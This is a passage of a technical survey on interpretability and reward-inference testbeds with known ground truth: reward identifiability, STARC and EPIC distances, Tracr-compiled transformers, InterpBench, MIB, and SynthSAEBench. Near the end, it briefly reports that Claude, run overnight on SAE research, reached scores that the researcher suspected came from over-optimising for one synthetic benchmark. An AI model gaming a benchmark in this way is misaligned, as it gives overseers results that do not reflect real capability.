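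| B to A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 | 8.1 | −1.9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 | 10 | 0 |

Under both reward functions, the best policy is to go to B and stay there. Moving beats staying by 0.9 in A, and staying beats moving by 1.9 in B. A softmax agent with β = 1 therefore leaves A with probability 0.71 and stays in B with probability 0.87, whichever reward function it has. But the two columns of rewards correlate at only about 0.02. If a method inferred one reward function when the agent had the other, a builder who scored it by that correlation would mark it wrong, even though no amount of behavioural data could distinguish the two.

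### What each behavioural model leaves open

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly which changes to the reward function leave the policy the same under each of the three models of behaviour that most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms use. They assume unlimited data and a correct model of behaviour.

Besides potential shaping, their answer includes a change they call S′-redistribution. When an action has a random result, only its expected reward affects behaviour. If an action leads to A or B with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 2 are equivalent to rewards of 1 and 1. The reward for a transition that never happens can take any value.

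| Assumed behaviour | Changes to the reward that leave the policy the same | What the policy determines |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over action values | Potential shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximising reward plus a bonus for unpredictable actions (maximal causal entropy) | Potential shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Optimal, with every optimal action in use | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | The best policies, but usually not the ranking of the rest |
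| Optimal, but not always using every optimal action | Some changes that alter which actions are optimal | Not even the full set of best policies |

Agents that make mistakes are more informative than perfect ones, because how often they make a mistake depends on how much reward they lose by it. Suppose moving from A to B also earned a reward of 1. An optimal agent would still go to B and stay, so an observer would see no change in its behaviour. A softmax agent with β = 1 would stay in B with probability 0.73 instead of 0.87, because it could now leave and have the chance to earn the reward for coming back.

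For the softmax and causal-entropy models, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the inferred reward is used only in the environment it came from, because all the candidate rewards rank policies in the same order there. These guarantees depend on a correct behavioural model. Skalse and Abate find that even mild errors in the model's discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

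The guarantee also fails when someone uses the inferred reward in a different environment. In the two-state world, a potential of 100 for B fits the agent's behaviour as well as a potential of 10. The resulting reward is 90 for moving to B, −100 for leaving it, −9 for staying in it and 0 for staying in A. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is still to go to B and stay. With γ = 0.95, the added terms no longer cancel, and the best policy under this reward is to leave B and stay in A, whereas under the true reward it is still to go to B and stay.

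Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after any change to the discount factor, however small, as long as actions affect what happens next. Any change to the transition probabilities has the same effect, because rewards that the original behaviour did not determine start to matter. In both cases, two reward functions that fit the original behaviour perfectly can be as far apart as possible in the new setting. These are worst cases. An algorithm biased towards rewards close to zero would be unlikely to return the reward function with 90 and −100 in it, but that bias would come from the algorithm's design, not from the agent's behaviour.

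### Scoring up to an equivalence class

A fair score should treat equivalent answers as equal, and Skalse and colleagues give a criterion for equivalence. Let f(R) be the data that reward function R produces, and let g(R) be whatever the user wants to compute from R, such as an optimal policy. The data are sufficient for computing g if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). A test builder can use the same g for scoring, and count an inferred reward function as correct if it gives the same value of g as the true one.

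A yes-or-no score doesn't show how bad a wrong answer is, so researchers have developed distances between reward functions. These have to be pseudometrics, which, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, can assign a distance of zero to two functions with different numbers in them. STARC (standardised reward comparison) distances, which *STARC* (2023) introduced, first convert each reward function to a standard form. One option is to choose any fixed policy, compute the value V of each state under it, and replace the reward for each action by its expected value of

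R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′).

If the policy in the two-state world is always to stay put, A is worth 0 and B is worth 10 under the true reward. The standard form of the true reward is then 9 for moving to B, −10 for leaving B and 0 for staying in either state, which is the same as the shaped reward in the table. Under the shaped reward, staying put earns 0 in both states, so both are worth 0 and standardising leaves the reward unchanged. The scorer then divides each standard form by its length, so that doubling every reward makes no difference, and takes half the straight-line distance between the results.

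| Inferred reward | Correlation with true reward | STARC distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| The shaped reward | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 for staying in B and 1 for moving to B | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 1 for staying in A, 0 otherwise | −0.33 | 0.999 |

Raw correlation ranks the second answer far above the first, although only the first is equivalent to the truth. The STARC distance ranks them correctly. It also separates the second answer, which is slightly off, from the third, which makes the agent seek the wrong state.

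An earlier distance, EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), also removes shaping first, then measures how far the correlation between the standardised rewards falls below 1. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) reports that EPIC correctly gave a distance of zero between equivalent rewards for which two other measures gave distances above zero. The EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one also predicted how well policies optimised for the learned reward would do, even in environments not used to learn the reward.

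EPIC needs no model of the environment, which is convenient but causes two problems. First, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), its standardising step evaluates a learned reward function outside its training distribution, where the values are inaccurate. Second, *STARC* proves that no distance of EPIC's kind is sound. Skalse and Abate call a distance sound if a small value guarantees that optimising one reward function loses little reward under the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC can assign a small distance to two opposite reward functions if both contain the same huge bonus for transitions that never occur.

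STARC distances are sound, and a large STARC distance also guarantees that some choice of policies would lose a lot of reward. They are therefore the better choice in a testbed, where the builder knows the transition probabilities and can compute them exactly. But a STARC distance applies to only one environment and one discount factor, so a builder who cares about transfer must recompute it for each new setting.

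### Separating what an agent wants from how it plans

All three behavioural models specify in advance how an agent turns its rewards into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer without that assumption. The paper divides an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy, and which contains all the agent's biases and limitations. The observer knows the agent's policy π and the environment perfectly, and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

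An agent's policy π is compatible with every reward function R, because there is a planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. Observing the agent in more environments can resolve some other ambiguities, but not necessarily this one. An observer who optimises a reward function chosen only for its fit can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

The natural defence is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Any pair that fits contains all the information in π, because applying p to R produces it. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. For an agent that goes to B and stays there, they include:

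- an agent with no preferences that simply follows π;
- an agent that receives 1 for each action π prescribes and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
- an agent that receives −1 for each of those actions and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A realistic account of a person would need much more information, such as the size of every bias. Armstrong and Mindermann cite anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. They argue that the policy does not contain this information, since people disagree about which choices are irrational and even change their own minds about it. A preference for simplicity would then favour the absurd accounts over the realistic one.

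The agent also has the same policy if every reward in the true pair has its sign reversed and the planner reverses the signs back before it plans. This program is only slightly longer, so simplicity can't distinguish an agent that is rewarded for being in B from one that is penalised for being in B and always plans to minimise its reward.

The complexity of realistic accounts is a conjecture with qualitative support, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. The other results are proven, but the proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair is the shortest program, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. This helps little in practice because designing such a language would require already knowing the true pair.

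A more practical reply is that people judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that an inference method needs such assumptions too. Inverse rational control, for example, assumes that the agent plans rationally.

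Another option is to learn the planner separately from the reward function. Skalse and Abate point out that the impossibility results apply when a method learns the two together from a single stream of data and favours the simplest combination. They report that in 2019 Shah and colleagues tried learning the two in separate steps and found significant practical challenges. A testbed makes the separation easier because the builder can show the method how a planner behaves under several known reward functions and then hide the next one, whereas nobody can supply known reward functions for people.

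### What a log of internal values settles

If a simulated agent's log includes its action values as well as its actions, potential shaping is no longer a problem, because the reward can be calculated from those values. The reward for staying in B equals the value of that action minus the discounted value of the best next action. In the two-state world, this gives 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 for the agent with the true reward and 0 − 0.9 × 0 = 0 for the agent with the shaped reward.

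The logged action values also determine the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β, but only doubling the rewards doubles the action values.

Action values can't show whether reward has been redistributed among an action's possible results, because they depend only on the action's expected reward. Skalse and Abate also prove that if a quantity is too ambiguous for some purpose, so is anything computed from it. Further analysis of logged action values therefore can't recover the original split. To recover it, the builder has to log the reward the agent assigns to each result, but results that never occur leave no entry. If the agent is handwritten, the builder can look up the missing numbers in the code.

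Internal values also help to separate reward from planning. An agent that considers only immediate reward does not need values computed several steps ahead, so a log with many such values is evidence that the agent plans ahead, provided its choices are shown to depend on them. It is harder to rule out a program that reverses both the sign of the reward and the rule for choosing. For example, one program stores 1 for staying in B and picks the largest number, while another stores −1 and picks the smallest. Their logs differ, but whether the stored number is a reward or a penalty depends on how the rest of the program uses it. Both programs seek B in the ordinary sense, so a sensible score would treat them as having the same goal.

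### Many mechanisms in one network

Even a complete record of a network's weights and activations may be consistent with several explanations of which algorithm it runs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check candidate explanations by brute force. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several combinations of logic gates compute XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". These combinations give the same outputs but use different intermediate steps.

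Interpretability researchers often look first for a circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour by itself, and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each neuron in these circuits, they listed the logic gates that matched its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 across all 85.

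Other researchers start from a candidate algorithm and search the network for neurons that carry its intermediate values. They test each match by swapping neuron values between runs, as interchange intervention training does. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms, yet 159 ways of locating them in the network passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

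As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the approach that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the approach that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and under 2% had exactly one location for an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

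Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network must have at least that many.

These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. Adding one harmless connection to a circuit makes it count as a second explanation, and XOR has only four input combinations, which don't constrain an explanation much. Networks with several tasks had fewer explanations, which suggests that richer behaviour would rule more of them out. But two different algorithms both fit perfectly, however the circuits are counted.

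Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they used toy networks, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why. They doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would help, because in their experiments that criterion still left more than one explanation. A stricter standard might help, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any part out.

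Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to steer a model, but a testbed also needs a rule for scoring answers. For reward functions, a theorem establishes which answers are equivalent, and STARC distances are consistent with it. Méloux and colleagues offer no such rule for mechanisms, so if a builder has written one algorithm into a network and a method reports another that passes every swap, the builder has to decide whether to count that answer as an error.

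## Transformers built to run a known program

Compiling an algorithm into a transformer requires a programming language whose operations match the network's parts. One such language is RASP, which Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021).

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. For each position, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions using attention heads, each of which computes a weighted average of values from different positions. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, process each position separately.

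RASP has an operation for each kind of layer. Its variables are sequences with one value per position, such as `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (0, 1, 2 and so on). An elementwise operation, such as multiplying `indices` by three, applies the same function at every position, as a feed-forward layer does. The `select` and `aggregate` operations together act as an attention head. The first compares two sequences to determine which positions each position reads from, and the second averages the values at those positions.

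Weiss and colleagues also trained transformers on tasks for which they had written RASP programs. The programs helped predict how many heads and layers the trained networks needed. But *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the networks' attention patterns matched the programs to varying degrees, and for reversing a sequence the match was only partial. A builder therefore can't rely on ordinary training to make a network run a particular program.

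### From three lines of code to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler for RASP programs. The paper's main example is a three-line program that outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x.

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives 1 wherever the token is x and 0 elsewhere.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` makes each position read from itself and all earlier positions.
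3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages `is_x` over those positions.

Tracr first builds a graph of these operations and lists the values each variable could take, which is a finite list because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It then translates each operation separately. The first line becomes a feed-forward block, and the other two become one attention head, with `select` setting where the head reads and `aggregate` setting what it copies. Finally, Tracr assigns the blocks to layers in a workable order, reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, and fills in the weight matrices.

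The `select` operation makes yes-or-no choices, but a real attention head gives every position some weight. Tracr approximates the yes-or-no choice by scoring selected positions 100 and unselected ones 0, so that after the softmax the selected positions share nearly all the weight equally. A marker at the start of the input can score 50, so that the head reads from it only when the program selects nothing else.

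The compiled network has 14 numbers per position. Twelve describe the input, including the token and its position, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The layers process the input x, a, c, x as follows.

| Layer | Operation | Values written at x, a, c, x |
|---|---|---|
| First attention | None | None |
| First feed-forward | Writes `is_x` | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Second attention | Writes `frac_prevs` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
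| Second feed-forward | None | None |

The two idle layers exist because the architecture alternates attention and feed-forward layers and always starts with attention. If a method identifies the first attention layer as detecting the letter x, the builder knows that the result is wrong.

### What compiled weights give away

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero and that no two features share a dimension. A method could exploit this by finding `is_x` as a single dimension that contains only zeros and ones, or by discarding the idle layers because their output is zero. Neither trick would work on a trained network that spreads its variables over shared dimensions.

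Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream so that variables no longer line up with single dimensions. They treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement, but say a method could also fail on them because it relies on something only trained models have. RASP leaves out some of what language models do. For example, circuits in language models often raise or lower the probability of a word, while a RASP program returns a definite answer.

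They also tried to make compiled models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The fraction program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A program that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 would mean they pointed the same way. The original network stored each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, but the compressed one seemed to store it as the size of a single value, so the compiler's labels no longer described it exactly.

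A more practical obstacle is that few researchers can write RASP quickly. For *TracrBench* (2024), Hannes Thurnherr and Jérémy Scheurer had language models write the programs, then checked the results automatically and by hand. They accepted 49 generated programs and wrote the rest themselves. Most programs use 3 to 10 RASP functions, although the longest has 43 function calls. The largest compiled network has 2.7 million parameters, compared with 117 million in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers often study.

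Mistakes by the language model do less harm here than in most code, because even a program that fails at its intended task accurately describes the network compiled from it. A builder could still use the network after correcting the task's name.

### Training a network to follow a program

Gupta and colleagues keep the known program but set the weights by training. They build on interchange intervention training, the swap-based method described earlier, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021).

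The trainer takes a program, a network and a mapping Π that assigns each program variable to components of the network. In most of InterpBench, the program is a Tracr transformer. The mapping pairs each of the Tracr transformer's feed-forward layers with the feed-forward layer at the same depth in the new network, and each of its heads with a randomly chosen head at that depth. The new network has up to four heads per layer, so some of its heads correspond to nothing in the program.

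Let Swap(M, b, s, V) be the output of model M on input b when V is set to the value it has on another input s. Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), Gupta and colleagues' version, has three loss terms.

| Loss term | Compares | With |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange | Swap(program, b, s, V) | Swap(network, b, s, Π(V)) |
| Strictness | The correct output for b | Swap(network, b, s, U), where U is a component outside the circuit |
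| Behaviour | The correct output for b | The network's output for b without any swap |

In the fraction program, suppose b is x, a, c, x and s is c, x, x, a. Swapping in `is_x` from s gives 0, 1, 1, 0, so the program's output changes from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The interchange loss pushes the network towards the same change when the trainer swaps the matching feed-forward layer. If the trainer swaps a head that the mapping leaves out, the strictness loss penalises any change in the network's output.

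The original method has no strictness loss, so components outside the circuit can affect the output as long as swaps inside the circuit work. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, of which only the first belongs to the circuit. Suppose the first node computes 3x + 2, the second x and the third −x, and the network adds them up. The network's output is always correct, and swapping the first node always has the predicted effect. But with b = 1 and s = 4, swapping the second node changes the output from 5 to 8. A method that reported the second node as important would be correct about the network but would be scored as wrong against the answer key.

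If the trainer swaps outside components one at a time, the others may learn to act as backups. For models they added later, Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped a random half of the outside components together. The strictness loss still allows an outside component to contribute a constant, and it applies only to inputs from the task. It also does not rule out other valid accounts of the same network, like those Méloux and colleagues found in XOR networks.

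### How good the known circuits are

The first version of InterpBench had 17 models, 16 of them for small algorithmic tasks such as removing repeated tokens or flagging spam by keyword. The current version has 86, after Gupta and colleagues added 10 models for programs of their own and 59 for programs from TracrBench.

The seventeenth model performs indirect object identification, a popular test case. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Researchers had worked out by hand how GPT-2 Small does this, and InterpBench's model follows a simplified version of their account. One step finds the repeated name, another marks it for suppression, and a third favours the remaining names.

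Gupta and colleagues show why the hand-made account is an unreliable ground truth for GPT-2 itself. When they swapped single components of GPT-2, some outside the supposed circuit affected the output more than some inside it. In their own 17 models, swapping a component outside the circuit almost never changed the output; the highest rate was 9%, on the fraction task. Networks trained without the strictness loss did much worse on this check.

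A harder check is to replace every component outside the circuit with its average activation at the same time. The models that sort inputs into categories then kept between 63% and 100% accuracy. None of the fraction model's answers were within 0.05 of the right one, and 84% were within 0.25, a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changing so many components together produces activations that the network never has in normal use. Even so, the answer key is more reliable about single components than about how the circuit performs alone, which might be expected because training swapped outside components one at a time.

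Gupta and colleagues assessed the realism of SIIT networks by comparing them with ordinary trained ones. For the fraction task, they compared the distribution of weights in one layer using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The compiled network's divergence from the ordinary one was 6.87, and the SIIT network's was 0.16. They also removed the components that a circuit-finding method rejected and tracked accuracy as the method became more selective. Averaged over five tasks, the accuracy of SIIT networks had a correlation of 0.80 with that of ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks.

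The weight comparison is weak evidence, since shuffling all the weights in a layer would destroy the computation but leave their distribution unchanged. The second result is more relevant because it concerns how a method behaves on the network. Networks trained without the strictness loss came slightly closer to ordinary ones on both measures (0.12 and 0.86), but Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small for a firm conclusion.

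### Scoring a circuit against the true one

Most circuit-finding methods give each edge, or connection between components, an importance score and keep the edges above a threshold. When the true circuit is known, researchers can measure what fraction of the kept edges belong to it (precision) and what fraction of its edges the method kept (recall). Both depend on the threshold, so researchers often report AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of true edges kept against the share of false edges kept as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

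In a network with ten edges, three of them in the circuit, a method might rank the circuit edges first, second and fifth. Of the 21 pairs of a circuit edge and a non-circuit edge, 19 have the circuit edge ranked higher, so the AUROC is 0.90. If the method keeps its top three edges, precision and recall are both two thirds.

AUROC can make a method look better than it is when the circuit is a small part of the network. Suppose 10 of a network's 1,000 edges are in the circuit. A method that ranks 50 edges from outside the circuit first and the 10 circuit edges next still scores about 0.95, although 50 of its top 60 edges are wrong.

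The known circuit can also be less detailed than the circuit a method finds. Circuit-finding methods often distinguish between an attention head's query, key and value inputs, but SIIT controls only the head as a whole. Gupta and colleagues therefore gave a method credit for finding the right head, whichever input it had picked.

They compared five methods on the 16 algorithmic tasks:

- ACDC works backwards from the output, removes each edge in turn and keeps those whose removal matters.
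- Subnetwork probing learns which parts it can switch off without harming performance, either for components or for single edges.
- Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing every edge at once.
- Its integrated-gradients version averages gradients over several steps, which makes the estimate more accurate.

The effect size here is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

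| Method compared with ACDC | Effect size in favour of ACDC | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.54 | 0.03 |

Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. The new result shows a clear difference when probing is done by component. When it is done by edge, the difference is tiny, and the p-value of 0.03 would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the ten pairwise comparisons among five methods.

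The ranking may also partly reflect how the test networks were trained. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap on the validation data worked. Small gradients would handicap subnetwork probing and plain edge attribution patching, which depend on gradients, but not ACDC. The gap between those two methods and ACDC could be smaller on an ordinary network.

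### How to remove a component

All these methods judge a component by the effect of removing it, which means replacing its activation with another value. That value can be zero, the component's average activation, or its activation on a different input (resampling). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that which circuit counts as the true one can depend on this choice.

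The clearest case is the compiled fraction program. Its attention head needs `is_x` from the feed-forward layer and each token's position directly from the input. Positions don't depend on the letters, so resampling the connection from the input to the head gives the head the same positions and leaves the output unchanged. Replacing the connection's values with zeros removes the positions and breaks the output. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero replacement but not under resampling.

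The developers of ACDC had tested it and two other methods on this program and on one that reverses a sequence. The methods replaced activations with resampled values, or approximated doing so, but the answer key was correct for replacing them with zeros, so all three appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues changed the key to match the methods, and adapted the two methods that worked on whole components to score edges instead. All three then recovered both circuits perfectly, so their apparent failure was at least partly due to the mismatched key.

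No choice of replacement values is neutral. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice is part of defining the task. Zeros are appropriate if working out positions counts as part of the task, and resampling is appropriate if the positions are given. The choice matters more with a language model, because there is no known program to check the circuit against. The hand-found circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 Small originally recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name, but other reasonable ways of running the test gave scores above 100% or below zero.

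Gupta and colleagues trained InterpBench's networks by swapping activations between inputs, so the known circuits are correct under resampling, which makes the same kind of swap. When they replaced activations with zeros instead, components outside the circuit sometimes had large effects. In a task about opening and closing brackets, zeroing one such component changed the output every time. They say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely correct, but also note that many researchers consider zero replacement unreliable. Either way, a fair test of an interpretability method has to specify which replacement the known circuits assume.

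### Known circuits since 2025

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark than the comparisons above, which date from 2024 or earlier. It has five models and two public leaderboards. Four of the models are ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and have no ground truth to check results against. The fifth is a small network trained in the style of InterpBench to run a known circuit for indirect object identification.

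For the ordinary models, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit reproduces:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)).

Here m is the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and for the answer to an altered input, and "nothing" is the model with every component replaced. They compute f for circuits that keep from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The circuit-model distance is the area between this curve and 1, so zero is best. Because the circuit is known, they can use AUROC instead.

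| Method | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) | Distance, GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Distance, Qwen 2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact removal of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching, average replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Edge attribution patching, resampling | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
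| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

All the distances in the table are for indirect object identification. Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across the ordinary models, but on the known circuit it tied with information flow routes, a method that looks for similar vectors without removing anything. Exact removal was best on GPT-2 Small but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run exact removal on too few examples, and that judging edges one at a time can miss their combined effect. Plain edge attribution patching, the weakest method on InterpBench's tasks, did reasonably well here.

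One network is not enough to rank the methods. The random ranking scored 0.44 rather than the expected 0.5, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance. But exact removal's score of 0.28 is a large discrepancy, and a reason not to assume that a faithful circuit is correct. Mueller and colleagues scored the known circuit by AUROC and the other models by distance, so we can't tell from the table whether the two measures disagree or the methods behave differently on this network. Scoring the known circuit both ways would separate these explanations.

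The benchmark's second track tests how well methods locate a variable, such as the carried 1 in two-digit addition, using swaps to check the location. For multiple-choice questions, several methods found features that acted much like the position of the right answer. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions in activation space from the proposed program, generally gave the best results. Features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations using a large learned dictionary, were no better than single neurons.

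No method did well at locating the carried 1. The best location in Llama 3.1 gave the predicted answer 65% of the time, and the results for Gemma 2 were at chance. Mueller and colleagues say that these models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that the methods can't detect. Someone who built a network to carry the 1 could tell which explanation applied to that network.

Newer methods have since raised scores on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition on it, found that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well for finding circuits. Nonlinear methods were substantially better at locating variables. The competition scored circuits by the area under the faithfulness curve, which measures how well they reproduce the model's behaviour, so higher scores don't show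 whether these techniques also recover more of a known circuit.

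## Synthetic activations with known features

A known circuit shows which components carry out a computation, but not which features, or directions in activation space, they use. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An SAE takes only activations as input, so testing one doesn't require a language model. Whoever builds the test can choose the features and calculate the activations from them.

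### More features than dimensions

A network that gave every feature its own dimension could represent only as many features as it has dimensions. Many researchers think language models avoid this limit through superposition, in which features outnumber dimensions and their directions aren't all perpendicular. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first fires, with strength 1, the activation has a projection of 1 on that feature's direction and −0.5 on the other two, so the active feature is easy to identify. When all three fire equally, they cancel out and the activation is zero, just as if none had fired. Superposition therefore works well only when few features fire at once.

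Synthetic tests generate each activation in four steps.

1. Choose a direction dᵢ for each feature, usually at random. The directions stay the same for every sample.
2. Decide which features fire in this sample.
3. Draw a strength cᵢ for each feature that fires, and set the others to zero.
4. Add up the directions, weighted by strength, plus an optional constant b: a = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b.

The SAE receives only a. Its encoder turns a into a long list of numbers called latents, most of them zero, and its decoder reconstructs a by multiplying each latent by a learned direction and adding the results. Training reduces the squared difference between a and the reconstruction while limiting the number of active latents, known as L0. Researchers hope that the learned directions will match the true ones and that each latent will fire when its feature does. But training doesn't directly optimize for either,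 and with a real model nobody can check them.

### A benchmark with 16,384 features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes a benchmark that generates activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, a feature's direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google.

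Three properties make the firing patterns more realistic. Firing rates are skewed, from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. Some features tend to fire together. 10,880 of the features form 128 trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does, and features with the same parent never fire together. For example, a feature for golden retrievers would fire only alongside its parent feature for dogs, and the dog feature would never fire alongside its sibling for birds. About 34 features fire in a typical sample.

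The benchmark's main score for learned directions is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs learned directions wⱼ with true directions dᵢ one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, and averages over the pairs:

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|,

where L is the number of latents, N is the number of features and all directions have length 1. Suppose an SAE with two latents has these cosine similarities with two true features.

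| | True feature 1 | True feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Learned direction 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Pairing each learned direction with the feature of the same number gives a mean of 0.45. The opposite pairing gives a higher mean, (0.6 + 0.7)/2 = 0.65, which is the MCC. A simpler score that matches each true feature to its closest learned direction would give 0.70, because it would use the first learned direction twice, even though that direction mixes both features.

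A second score, F1, treats each latent as a detector for the feature that best matches it. It combines precision (how often the feature is active when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is active).

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents.

- Standard SAEs penalise the sum of the latents' activations.
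- BatchTopK SAEs keep only the largest activations across a batch of samples.
- JumpReLU SAEs set activations below a learned threshold to zero.
- Matryoshka SAEs, here a version of BatchTopK, also have to reconstruct the activation from just their first latents.
- Matching pursuit SAEs select latents one at a time.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 in the main comparison, but their reconstructions explained relatively little of the variance in the activations. Matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly, so a researcher choosing an SAE by reconstruction alone, as one might with a real model, would have picked the wrong type. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed about equally well.

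The best Matryoshka SAEs reached an F1 of only about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained most of the information the SAEs missed. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher describes leaving Claude, a language model, to improve SAEs on the benchmark overnight. F1 rose to 0.95 and soon afterwards to 0.97, but in a comment under the post the researcher suspected that many of the high scores came from over-optimising for this one synthetic model.

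### How matching pursuit fits the overlap

A matching pursuit SAE selects the latent whose direction has the largest projection on the activation, subtracts that projection, and repeats on what is left. This is more flexible than the usual encoder, which computes all its latents in one pass. To test whether the flexibility helped, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the same features overlap more.

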